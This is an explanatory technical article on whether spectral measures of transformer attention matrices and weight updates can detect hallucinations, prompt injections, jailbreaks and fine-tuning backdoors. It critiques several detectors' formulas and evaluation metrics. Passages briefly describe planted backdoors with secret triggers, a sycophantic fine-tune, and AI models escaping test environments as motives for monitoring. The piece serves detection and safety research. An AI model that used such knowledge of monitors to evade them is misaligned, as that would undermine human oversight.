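# Can Spectral Properties of Attention Matrices Predict Safety-Relevant Behavior in Transformers?

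## The matrices, the behaviors and three meanings of "predict"

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer's central operation is attention, which moves information between places in a text. For each text, the transformer computes a set of tables, called attention matrices, that record how strongly attention connects each pair of places.

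The spectrum of a matrix is the set of its eigenvalues or singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks the vectors it multiplies. Researchers have computed spectra for attention matrices and for the weights a model learns in training. Some claim that these values can be used to tell how the model will behave, for instance whether its answer is false or whether someone has planted a backdoor in it. Judging these claims requires a little linear algebra and attention to what "predict" means, because the word refers to several different tasks in this literature.

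### How a transformer produces an attention matrix

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In the original transformer, each vector had 512 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a residual stream. Each layer computes a result from the current vectors, and a bypass called the residual connection carries the old vectors around the layer to where the result is added to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

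Each layer has a feed-forward network, which works on every token's vector separately, and an attention block, which moves information between tokens. The attention block consists of several heads running in parallel, eight in the original transformer. Each head has its own query, key, value and output weights. Multiplying a token's vector by the query weights gives its query, a shorter vector that encodes what information is relevant to that token. Multiplying by the key weights gives its key, which encodes what information the token can supply. The head scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query with the other's key and dividing it by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, large scores would leave almost no gradient for training.

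Two operations turn the scores into an attention matrix. The model first sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which limits each token's attention to itself and earlier tokens. It then applies the softmax function to each row, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total. Scores of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12, and a score of minus infinity becomes 0. In symbols, A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K hold the queries and keys as rows and d is the key length. Row *i* of A gives the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to itself and to each earlier token, and every row sums to 1.

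The value weights turn each token's vector into a value, the head averages the values according to the shares in A, and the output weights map that average back to full length for the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that which tokens a head reads is completely separable from what it moves. The query and key weights determine A, and the value and output weights determine the content. Two heads with identical attention matrices can therefore write entirely different things into the residual stream. A is also an incomplete measure of influence, because a token with a large share and a tiny value vector contributes little, as Ferrando and colleagues note.

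### Attention matrices, weights and weight updates

A model computes its attention matrices from the input, so different texts give different matrices. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head produces a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 of them.

Weight matrices are fixed after training and don't change with the input. Their size depends on the model's design rather than on the length of the text. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) prove in *Attention is not all you need* that the output of a network with attention layers but no feed-forward networks is a sum of terms PXW, plus a constant. Here X is the input, P is a product of attention matrices, and W is a product of weight matrices. P depends on the input and mixes tokens with one another, while W is the same for every input and acts on each token's vector separately.

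A weight update, ΔW = W(after) − W(before), is the change in a model's weights from fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on new data. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to follow instructions, and an attacker can use it to plant a backdoor. Computing ΔW requires the weights of both the fine-tuned model and the exact model it was fine-tuned from.

A result about attention matrices applies to a model running on particular texts. Extending it to the weights requires a separate argument.

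### Eigenvalues, singular values and rank

If a text has two tokens and the second splits its attention evenly between itself and the first, the head's attention matrix A has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), because the first token can attend only to itself. If the tokens' values are the single numbers 4 and 2, multiplying A by (4, 2) gives (4, 3). The first token keeps its 4, and the second gets the average of the two values.

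An eigenvector is an input that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The pair (1, 1) comes out as (1, 1), so 1 is an eigenvalue. Every attention matrix has this eigenvalue, since averaging equal numbers changes nothing. The pair (0, 1) comes out as (0, 0.5), so the other eigenvalue is 0.5. Both are on the diagonal of A, because when all entries above the diagonal are zero, the diagonal entries are the eigenvalues. In a language model's attention matrix, each diagonal entry is the share of attention a token gives to itself.

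Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches an input when the output may point in a different direction. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA. Here AᵀA has the rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), its eigenvalues are 1.309 and 0.191, and the singular values of A are 1.144 and 0.437. Each singular value has an input direction and an output direction, called singular vectors. An input along (0.97, 0.23) produces an output along (0.85, 0.53) that is 1.144 times as long, which is the most A can stretch any input.

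Swapping the two rows of A gives each token the other's result. The singular values stay the same, but the eigenvalues become 1 and −0.5. A language model cannot produce the swapped matrix as an attention matrix, but weight matrices have no such restriction, and those that do quite different things can share every singular value. Anyone who claims to infer a behavior from singular values alone therefore has to explain why the directions do not matter.

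Rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A has rank 2. If the second token attended only to the first, both rows would be (1, 0), the rank would be 1, and both tokens would receive the same result. This could happen with an extreme attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. Sometimes the model's design alone makes the rank low. In the original transformer, the product of a head's query and key weights is a 512-by-512 matrix, but its rank cannot exceed 64, the length of a key.

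Large trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers use softer counts. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compares five of them, two of which come up often:

- Effective rank divides each singular value by their sum, takes the entropy of the resulting shares, and raises *e* to that power. For A it is 1.80.
- Stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. For A it is 1.15.

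Stable rank gives far more weight to the strongest direction than effective rank does, and the two can differ widely on real matrices. In one of Altaf's fine-tunes of a small Qwen model on instruction data, the weight update's effective rank averaged 82% of the maximum possible and its stable rank averaged 10%. Calling an update "low-rank" therefore means little without naming the measure.

Altaf also explains why ΔW is hard to detect from the spectrum of W. Adding ΔW to W can shift each singular value of W by no more than the largest singular value of ΔW. Many fine-tuning updates are small relative to the weights, so they barely change the large singular values of W, however much they change the model's behavior.

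### The behaviors at issue

Instruction following is the plainest of these behaviors: the model does, or fails to do, what its user or developer asked.

False answers are called hallucinations, and studies often define the term broadly. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) counts any incorrect answer to a quiz-style question as a hallucination and uses another language model to grade the answers. For models that operate software tools, *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) applies the term to tool calls that have valid syntax but the wrong meaning.

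Manipulation covers jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model is supposed to process, such as a web page. *BASIS* (2026) counts an injection as successful only if the model follows the hidden instruction instead of the developer's, so it trains its detectors on separate labels for the presence of an injection and for an actual breach. In the comparisons of *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), two detectors flagged failed attacks more readily than successful ones. A likely reason is that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore to reject.

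A backdoor is behavior that someone planted during training and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Unlike a false answer, a backdoor is a property of the whole model, so it is present even when the current input and output are harmless.

### Why people hope for a link

Spectra take little compute to calculate. Binkowski and colleagues collected all their attention matrices on a single GPU and did the remaining computation on CPUs. Calculating spectra also requires no knowledge of the attack. A tester can compute the singular values of a weight update without knowing that a backdoor trigger exists, whereas finding the backdoor by prompting the model requires hitting on the trigger.

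Weights and updates, unlike attention matrices, can be inspected without running the model. This is useful to people who receive a finished model without its training or test data, the case Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) had in mind in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives a newer motive, the trouble caused by models that escape from their testing environments. Its experiments used language models, not spectra, to read the raw weights of small networks, and these models could often tell which network was suspicious but not what it did. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a similar test on two fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model, one of them sycophantic. In four attempts, a language model failed to identify the sycophantic version from the weights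 alone, but it succeeded when given attention patterns from runs of the two models. Four attempts on one pair are weak evidence, but they suggest that the matrix that is easiest to inspect may not contain the relevant information.

### Flagging, ranking and forecasting

Much of the literature on attention spectra is about flagging, which means deciding whether a particular input or output is bad. Binkowski and colleagues train a probe, a small classifier, to score how likely an answer is to be wrong, using numbers derived from that answer's attention matrices. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* applies such a check after a model writes a tool call and before the software executes it.

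Ranking compares whole models. Martin and colleagues computed weight spectra for hundreds of published networks and asked whether metrics based on these spectra ranked the networks in the same order as their reported test results. Among 19 image classifiers of one family, a metric built from a power-law exponent had a rank correlation of 0.89 in magnitude with those results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Martin and colleagues say they do not aim to evaluate a single model.

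Forecasting means saying what a model will do before anyone has tested for it, or under conditions no test has covered. Safety work needs this kind of prediction most because, as *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes, a behavior too rare to show up in testing can still occur after release. The clearest example, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), does not use spectra. It estimates the probability that each test query produces a harmful response. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which let the researchers make forecasts for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

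A probe that succeeds at flagging may still fail at the other two tasks. It learns from labelled examples, so somebody must already have observed the behavior many times. It also learns from differences between answers by the same model, and those differences may not mean the same thing in models with other sizes and designs. Binkowski and colleagues found that the most informative single layer varied between models, and they had to search for it each time. A probe may also succeed for a reason unrelated to the model's dispositions. If hard questions tend to be longer, a quantity that tracks length will separate right answers from wrong ones without showing what the model does elsewhere.

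The implication also fails in the other direction. A model's weight spectrum is a fixed list of numbers, so on its own it cannot distinguish the model's true answers from its false ones. Ranking models correctly by test accuracy also doesn't reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model can score normally on every test that lacks the trigger.

### Measuring a detector

A case is positive if it has the property in question, such as being a false answer. The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive. Recall is the share of positive cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive.

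Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Take a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and give it 100,000 cases:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 45,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 2,500 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 1.8% |

Test sets often contain about as many attacks as harmless inputs, but attacks may be very rare in ordinary use. A detector whose alarms are nearly all correct on such a test set can therefore raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

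Most studies report AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Binkowski and colleagues reached 0.889 for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, so a wrong answer scored higher than a right one about 89 times in 100. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) shows by simulation that AUROC does not change with the base rate. It is therefore good for comparing detectors across datasets but unsuitable for estimating how many alarms will be false. In the paper's example, with recall and false positive rate held constant, precision was 0.87 with one positive case for every nine negatives and 0.39 with one for every 99.

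AUROC also averages over every alarm threshold, including thresholds that flag half of all harmless inputs. Two detectors with equal AUROC can differ greatly at the strict thresholds that a working system needs. Richardson and colleagues suggest computing the area only up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 10%. Even 10% is far too high for a detector that screens millions of requests.

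## Computing an attention spectrum and knowing what it measures

An attention matrix has more than one spectrum. Researchers may compute its eigenvalues, its singular values, or the eigenvalues of a graph Laplacian. The Laplacian is a matrix built from the connection strengths in a network where tokens are the nodes and attention supplies the connections. Published work uses at least three versions of it. These spectra depend on different features of the attention pattern, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

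Two small heads show most of the differences. Both process three tokens, and each row below lists one token's attention to tokens 1, 2 and 3.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |

The heads differ only in the last row. In head A the third token reads mostly from the first token, and in head B it reads mostly from the second.

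### Eigenvalues and the log-determinant

Write aᵢⱼ for the share of attention that token *i* gives to token *j*. In a model that reads left to right, every entry above the diagonal is zero, which makes the matrix lower triangular. Its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, as in the earlier two-token example, and the determinant shows why. Subtracting an eigenvalue λ from each diagonal entry makes the determinant zero, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, which gives

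(a₁₁ − λ)(a₂₂ − λ) … (a_NN − λ) = 0

for a text of N tokens. The solutions are a₁₁, a₂₂ and so on, the attention each token pays to itself. The largest is always a₁₁ = 1, since no share exceeds 1.

Heads A and B both have eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.1. Redistributing a token's attention among earlier tokens doesn't change the eigenvalues, as long as the token's attention to itself stays the same. The eigenvalues therefore don't show which other tokens a token attends to, which is what most people want to know about attention.

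The argument assumes that tokens cannot attend to later ones. It fails for masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several steps and let tokens attend in both directions. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies these models.

The log-determinant score of LLM-Check, an early hallucination detector, is computed from the same diagonal. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The score for a layer is the average of log aᵢᵢ over all tokens and heads. Heads A and B both have a determinant of 0.01 and an average log aᵢᵢ of −1.54. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes the score as a measure of "self-focus" and takes a weak diagonal as a possible sign of hallucination. "Self-focus" is a more accurate description than "log-determinant",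 which suggests a property of the whole matrix.

### Singular values

Singular values do depend on the entries below the diagonal. They are 1.570, 0.110 and 0.058 for head A, and 1.358, 0.797 and 0.009 for head B. In head A, all three tokens receive nearly the same mixture, mostly the first token's value, so one direction accounts for almost all of the output. In head B, the third token receives a different mixture, which requires a second direction.

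The largest singular value lies between 1 and the square root of the number of tokens. It reaches the upper limit when every token attends only to the first one. A large value therefore indicates that many tokens attend to the same place, but the value also grows with the length of the text, since the limit is 3.2 for 10 tokens and 31.6 for 1,000.

### Attention sinks

Language models commonly concentrate attention on one token, often the first, which then acts as an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found an obvious sink even on random token sequences, and similar sinks in chat models and their base models. A sink alone is therefore normal in these models and not a sign of trouble. In Mistral and Llama models, the sink disappeared when the input was a single token repeated.

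The usual measure is the sink score, the average share of attention that a token receives from itself and all later tokens:

sᵢ = (aᵢᵢ + aᵢ₊₁,ᵢ + … + a_N,ᵢ) / (N − i + 1)

The denominator is a common source of error. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) gives it as T − i, where T is the number of tokens, but numbers the tokens from 1, so the formula as printed divides by zero for the last token. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) numbers the tokens from 0, which makes the same expression correct. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) divides by the full length of the text for every token. This gives the same score as the formula above for the first token but a different score for later ones. The second token of head B, for example, scores 0.30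 instead of 0.45.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* counts sinks across a model by setting a threshold and reporting the share of heads in which a given token's score exceeds it. The result depends on the threshold and on the layer. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that the first-token sink in Qwen3-4B becomes prominent only after layer 7, where the vector at that position suddenly becomes much longer. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* describes further sinks that appear where the first token's score is lowest and last for 2 to 22 layers.

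A sink with a high score may have little effect on the output, since sinks often have short value vectors. Binkowski and colleagues (2026) argue that the sinks useful for detecting false answers are those with unusually long value vectors. They found that the difference in attention output length between right and wrong answers peaked in the middle layers, as did the weights of their probe. The two patterns did not match in some layers, and they do not claim that sinks cause the errors.

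### The Laplacian that measures sinks

The 2025 detector by Binkowski and colleagues uses a Laplacian because they hypothesized that hallucinations involve bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens. To compute it, they subtract the attention matrix from a diagonal matrix D. Entry dᵢᵢ of D is the sum of column *i* of the attention matrix, divided by the number of nonzero entries in that column.

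Softmax gives every permitted token a share above zero. The nonzero entries in column *i* are therefore the ones in rows *i* to N, and there are N − i + 1 of them. That makes dᵢᵢ equal to the sink score sᵢ. Subtracting a triangular matrix from a diagonal one leaves a triangular matrix, whose eigenvalues are again its diagonal entries:

λᵢ = sᵢ − aᵢᵢ

Each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself, an identity the 2026 paper describes as surprising. The calculation needs a small correction for some models. For example, Mistral 7B uses a sliding window that sets attention to distant tokens to zero, so the average covers only the tokens whose window includes token *i*.

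For head A, the sink scores are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10, and the eigenvalues are −0.10, 0 and 0. For head B, the sink scores are 0.67, 0.45 and 0.10, and the eigenvalues are −0.33, 0.35 and 0. This Laplacian does distinguish the two heads, because moving the third token's attention from the first column to the second changes both column averages.

The identity weakens the original motivation. If a detector works with these eigenvalues, that is evidence that average attention received, minus self-attention, differs between right and wrong answers. The detector's success tells us nothing about bottlenecks, because the eigenvalues don't depend on which later tokens supplied the attention.

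The formula implies that the first token's eigenvalue can never exceed zero, because its self-attention is 1 and its sink score is at most 1. In head A, the strongest sink has the lowest eigenvalue. The two detectors are therefore closely related but use different information. The 2025 detector sorts the eigenvalues and keeps the largest *k* from each head, so it can discard the first token. The 2026 detector sorts the sink scores, and the top score nearly always belongs to a token in the prompt, typically the marker that opens the text.

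Scores also become less stable towards the end of a text, where each average covers only a few tokens. The second token of head B scores 0.45 because a single later token attended to it, so it is hardly a sink in the usual sense. In the 2026 paper, tokens from the model's answer appear more often among the lower-ranked sinks than at the top. These short averages may explain part of that pattern, because the answer is at the end of the text.

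### The symmetrised graph and the Fiedler value

Valentin Noël, a researcher at the consultancy Devoteam, has developed another route in a series of papers beginning with *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). It produces one graph per layer instead of one per head. In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, the steps are:

1. Replace each pair of shares aᵢⱼ and aⱼᵢ by their average. The connection between two tokens then has one strength and no direction.
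2. Combine the heads of a layer into one matrix W, weighting each head by its "attention mass", the sum of all its entries.
3. Sum each row of W, put the sums on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the Laplacian L = D − W.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of L.

The weighting in step 2 has no effect. Every row of an attention matrix sums to 1, so every head has a mass of N and receives the same weight. *Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) reports as a robustness check that mass weighting and plain averaging lead to the same qualitative conclusions, but the two had to agree because they are the same calculation.

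Step 3 cancels each token's attention to itself, which appears in both D and W. The resulting Laplacian depends only on attention between different tokens, unlike the eigenvalues of the attention matrix, which depend only on the attention tokens pay to themselves.

The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0. The second-smallest, called the Fiedler value or algebraic connectivity, is low when the graph is easy to split in two. It is the lowest possible total of wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all pairs of tokens, where wᵢⱼ is the pair's connection strength and xᵢ is a number assigned to token i. These numbers must add up to 0, and their squares must add up to 1. If the text nearly falls into two separate parts, giving one part positive numbers and the other negative numbers produces a low total, because few strong connections link the two parts.

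In head A, the connection strengths are 0.45 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.40 between tokens 1 and 3, and 0.05 between tokens 2 and 3. In head B, the last two values are swapped, which is equivalent to exchanging tokens 1 and 2 in head A's graph. Eigenvalues do not depend on how the tokens are numbered, so both heads have the same eigenvalues, including a Fiedler value of 0.52, and no metric computed from these eigenvalues alone can distinguish them.

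Averaging the heads discards more information. If A and B are the two heads of one layer, their averaged graph has a Fiedler value of 0.675, which is higher than either head's own. The Fiedler value of an average is never lower than the average of the Fiedler values and can be higher, so a layer may appear well connected even though each of its heads is fragmented.

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* interprets a high Fiedler value as efficient information flow and a low one as fragmented attention. Working out the value for a few simple patterns shows the limits of that interpretation:

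| Attention pattern | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every token reads only the first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every token reads itself and all earlier tokens equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every token splits its attention between itself and the first | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Every token reads only the one before it | 0.049 | 0.0005 |

A complete sink, where every token attends only to the first, has the same Fiedler value as perfectly even attention, even though it passes on only the first token's value vector. If every later token gives the first at least a share *s* of its attention, the Fiedler value is at least *s*/2. A high Fiedler value in a layer with a strong sink may therefore reflect little more than the sink. A low Fiedler value may mean that tokens attend to their neighbours or to themselves, and either pattern can be useful.

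### Normalised versions

Long texts and strong sinks give some tokens much larger row sums than others. A normalised Laplacian compensates by dividing each connection strength by the square root of the product of the two tokens' row sums: L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2. *Catching Contamination Before Generation* (2025) uses this version, while *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* uses the unnormalised, or combinatorial, Laplacian.

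| Eigenvalues | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Column-normalised Laplacian of the 2025 detector | −0.10, 0, 0 | −0.33, 0.35, 0 |
| Combinatorial Laplacian | 0, 0.52, 1.28 | 0, 0.52, 1.28 |
| Normalised Laplacian | 0, 0.91, 1.20 | 0, 0.58, 1.46 |

Normalisation separates the two heads because it uses the row sums, which include self-attention. The first token attends only to itself, so its row sum is large, and after normalisation the eigenvalues depend on which tokens connect to it. Noël found the same direction of change under the symmetric normalisation above and a "random-walk" version that divides each row of D − W by its row sum. These two always have identical eigenvalues, so their agreement adds no evidence. Their agreement with the combinatorial version does add evidence, but the example shows that the normalised and combinatorial versions don't always agree.

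A paper's stated formula may also differ from the one behind its numbers. In *Spectral Archaeology*, Noël specifies the combinatorial Laplacian but reports a Fiedler value of about 0.90 for ordinary English sentences in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. That formula cannot give such a high value for a text of more than two tokens. The last token receives attention from no other token, so after step 1 its connections add up to at most 0.5. The Fiedler value cannot exceed N/(N − 1) times the total connection strength of any one node, so its limit for N tokens is N/(2(N − 1)), or 0.56 for 10 tokens and 0.51 for 50. A normalised Laplacian can produce values near 0.90, and gives exactly 1 when every token attends only to the first. The paper also reports an English value of 0.94 for another Microsoft model, Phi-2, in one table and 0.20 to 0.30 in another. Comparisons within one of its experiments may still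 be sound, but its absolute values are not a usable reference for other work.

### Three measures that also use hidden states

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* computes three more numbers per layer, each using both the graph and the hidden states, which are the vectors the residual stream holds for each token. These measures come from graph signal processing, which studies how data vary across a network.

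Each eigenvector of L assigns a number to every token. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give similar numbers to strongly connected tokens, and those with large eigenvalues give them very different numbers. Researchers call the two kinds low-frequency and high-frequency modes, by analogy with sound. Let X be the matrix of hidden states, with one row per token. Multiplying X by the transposed matrix of eigenvectors expresses the hidden states as a mixture of modes. The energy of a mode is the squared length of its row in the product, and pₘ is the share of the total energy in mode *m*.

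- Smoothness is 1 − Tr(XᵀLX) / (λ_N‖X‖²), where λ_N is the largest eigenvalue of L and ‖X‖² is the sum of all squared entries of X. The trace term adds up the squared differences between tokens' hidden states, weighted by connection strength. Smoothness is 1 when all hidden states are identical and falls as strongly connected tokens become more different.
- Spectral entropy is −Σ pₘ log pₘ. It is 0 when one mode has all the energy and log N when all modes have equal shares.
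- The high-frequency energy ratio is the share of energy in the modes with *m* > N/2, roughly the upper half.

In a minimal example, each token's hidden state is a single number, 1 for the first token and 0 for the others. Smoothness is 0.33 for head A and 0.61 for head B, and spectral entropy is 0.65 for A and 1.04 for B. The high-frequency energy ratio is 0.67 for both. Smoothness and spectral entropy therefore distinguish the two heads, which the Fiedler value does not, but only because the tokens' hidden states differ. If all three hidden states were identical, every measure would be the same for both heads.

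A change in one of these measures may therefore come from the attention, the hidden states or both. The term "attention topology", which *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* uses in its title to describe the method, is accurate only for the Fiedler value. When the first token's vector is far longer than the rest, as *What Makes Position Zero Special?* found in Qwen3-4B, that token supplies most of the energy and largely determines all three measures.

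In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by leaving out the special opening token and rescaling each row to sum to 1 again. They also pair a layer's attention with the hidden states that enter the layer, since those produce the queries and keys. Using the states that leave the layer will give different numbers. They report *e* raised to the entropy, which can be read as the number of modes in use. This is 1.9 for head A and 2.8 for head B.

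Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. In *Spectral Archaeology*, "spectral entropy" is the entropy of the eigenvalues after each is divided by their sum. It doesn't depend on the hidden states and equals 0.87 bits for both heads. The same paper describes its smoothness index as the trace term divided by the size of the hidden states. By that formula, a larger value means rougher data, but the paper classifies models with the largest values as "smooth".

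### What the calculation costs

Reading the self-attention values takes N numbers per head, and the column averages take one pass through the matrix, so neither needs an eigenvalue algorithm. The symmetrised matrix does need one because it is not triangular. A full decomposition takes a number of steps proportional to N³, and converting hidden states of length *d* into modes takes another N²*d*. The Lanczos method reduces the N³ term to N²*k* by finding only the *k* eigenvalues required. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* puts the added time at 10 to 50 milliseconds for tool calls shorter than 200 tokens.

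Memory is the greater obstacle for long texts. At two bytes per entry, the attention matrices of a model with 32 layers of 32 heads take up about 2 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens and about 205 gigabytes for 10,000. A monitor could save memory by processing one layer at a time and discarding its matrices, but software built for speed avoids storing full attention matrices at all. Binkowski and colleagues (2026) note that efficient use of their method would require a specialised kernel, a low-level GPU program that computes the scores without storing the matrices.

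The number of features can also be large. Ten sink scores from each head of Llama-3.2-3B make 6,720 numbers per answer, which is more than the number of labelled answers in some of the test sets. The 2025 detector compresses its features to 512 before training the probe. The 2026 paper omits that step but, in a separate analysis, uses a penalty that sets most of the probe's weights to zero, leaving between 1% and 4% of the features.

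### Dependence on length and tokenization

Several of these numbers change with the length of a text even if the model follows the same attention rule. When every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the average log self-attention is −1.51 for 10 tokens and −5.91 for 1,000. The Fiedler value of purely local attention is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the length. Spectral entropy has a higher maximum in longer texts. Sink scores are averages, which removes the most obvious effect of length, but the largest *k* are still chosen from more scores in a longer text. The 2025 detector needs at least *k* tokens to produce *k* eigenvalues, so Binkowski and colleagues limited *k* to 50 for datasets that contained texts of fewer than 100 tokens.

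Noël tested the effect of length directly in a study of active and passive English sentences. In Phi-3, the passive version lowered the Fiedler value by 0.18 on average for standard sentences and by 0.13 for sentences padded with adjectives. The drop was smaller in the padded sentences, which is a problem for any detector with a fixed threshold.

Tokenization changes both the sequence length and the nodes of the graph. Leaving out the opening marker can also change the spectrum. Heads A and B shared all their eigenvalues when the first token was included. With that token removed and the rows rescaled, the last token in head A splits its attention evenly between the two remaining tokens, while the last token in head B gives 89% to the other token and 11% to itself. The eigenvalues are now 1 and 0.5 for head A, and 1 and 0.11 for head B.

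In a larger test on Phi-4, Noël compared 30 Japanese sentences in standard script, the same sentences in Latin letters, and their English translations. The average Fiedler value was 0.78 for standard script and 0.25 for both the romanised Japanese and the English. He concludes that connectivity depends on how densely the tokens carry information, not on the language. The comparison shows that meaning alone doesn't determine the value, but it doesn't isolate density, because changing the script also changes the number of tokens and how familiar the text is to the model. In pilot runs, romanised sentences without a final punctuation mark had inflated connectivity, which Noël attributes to the model treating them as code or lists. A threshold chosen on English prose could therefore trigger an alarm because of a change of script or a missing full stop.

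Bao and colleagues controlled tokenization more tightly. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sequences of three-digit numbers separated by commas, where each number and each comma is one token, and compared sequences of equal length, up to 500 tokens. Constant and simple repeating sequences produced better-connected graphs and smoother hidden states than chaotic ones, and the differences became clearer as the sequences grew longer. Length and tokenization cannot explain these differences, and neither can model errors, since the measurements were taken on the input. The regularity of a text alone can change the measures that other studies use to detect false answers.

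## Checking for rank collapse and what it implies for behavior

Rank collapse is the tendency of token representations to become nearly identical as attention layers stack up. It happens because each attention layer replaces part of a token's vector with an average over other tokens' vectors, and repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike. In the extreme case, all tokens have the same vector, and the matrix of hidden states, with one row per token, has rank 1. The mathematics of this process is precise, but most of it concerns simplified or untrained networks.

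### The theorem

Dong and colleagues measure how far a matrix X of hidden states is from total collapse. They take the closest matrix to X in which every row is the same vector x, written 1xᵀ, and define the residual as the difference:

res(X) = X − 1xᵀ

The residual is zero when all tokens have the same vector. It is unrelated to the residual connection. The size of a residual matrix M is ‖M‖₁,∞ = √(‖M‖₁‖M‖∞), where ‖M‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values and ‖M‖∞ is the largest row sum.

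The theorem covers a network of L attention layers with one head each, no residual connections and no feed-forward networks:

‖res(output)‖₁,∞ ≤ (4β/√d)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖₁,∞^(3^L)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and β is an upper bound on ‖W_QK‖₁‖W_V‖₁,∞ in every layer, where W_QK is the product of the query and key weights and W_V is the value weight matrix. With H heads per layer, 4β becomes 4βH, and β also includes the output weights.

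The 3 comes from how a single layer uses the residual. X equals 1xᵀ + R, where R is the residual, and the attention scores are computed from X W_QK Xᵀ. Adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax, so most of the terms in this product either drop out or give every token the same attention pattern. Only R W_QK Rᵀ makes one token's pattern differ from another's, and it contains R twice. Those patterns are then used to average tokens that differ only by R, which adds a third factor. One layer therefore turns a residual of size r into one of size at most c·r³, with c = 4β/√d. Each further layer cubes the residual again, so after L layers the exponent is 3^L.

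With β = 1 and d = 64, c is 0.5. These values make the arithmetic easy and are not typical of trained models.

| Layers | Bound if the residual starts at 1 | Bound if it starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 0.0000000000009 | 2.2 trillion |

The bound shrinks only if the starting residual is below 1/√c, which is 1.41 here. Above that, it doesn't guarantee collapse, but Dong and colleagues observed collapse well outside the region where it does. Multiplying fixed averaging matrices would shrink the residual by a roughly constant factor per layer. Dong and colleagues estimate that a fall from 1,000 to 1 would take about a dozen layers at that rate and two or three at the cubic rate.

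### Removing residual connections from trained models

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019. They ran 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies through each model, before and after training, and tracked the size of the residual relative to the whole matrix. Without residual connections, every model collapsed within a few layers. Keeping the feed-forward networks did not seem to help. Dong and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from that result, because removing the residual connections from a trained model gives its feed-forward networks inputs unlike those they were trained on.

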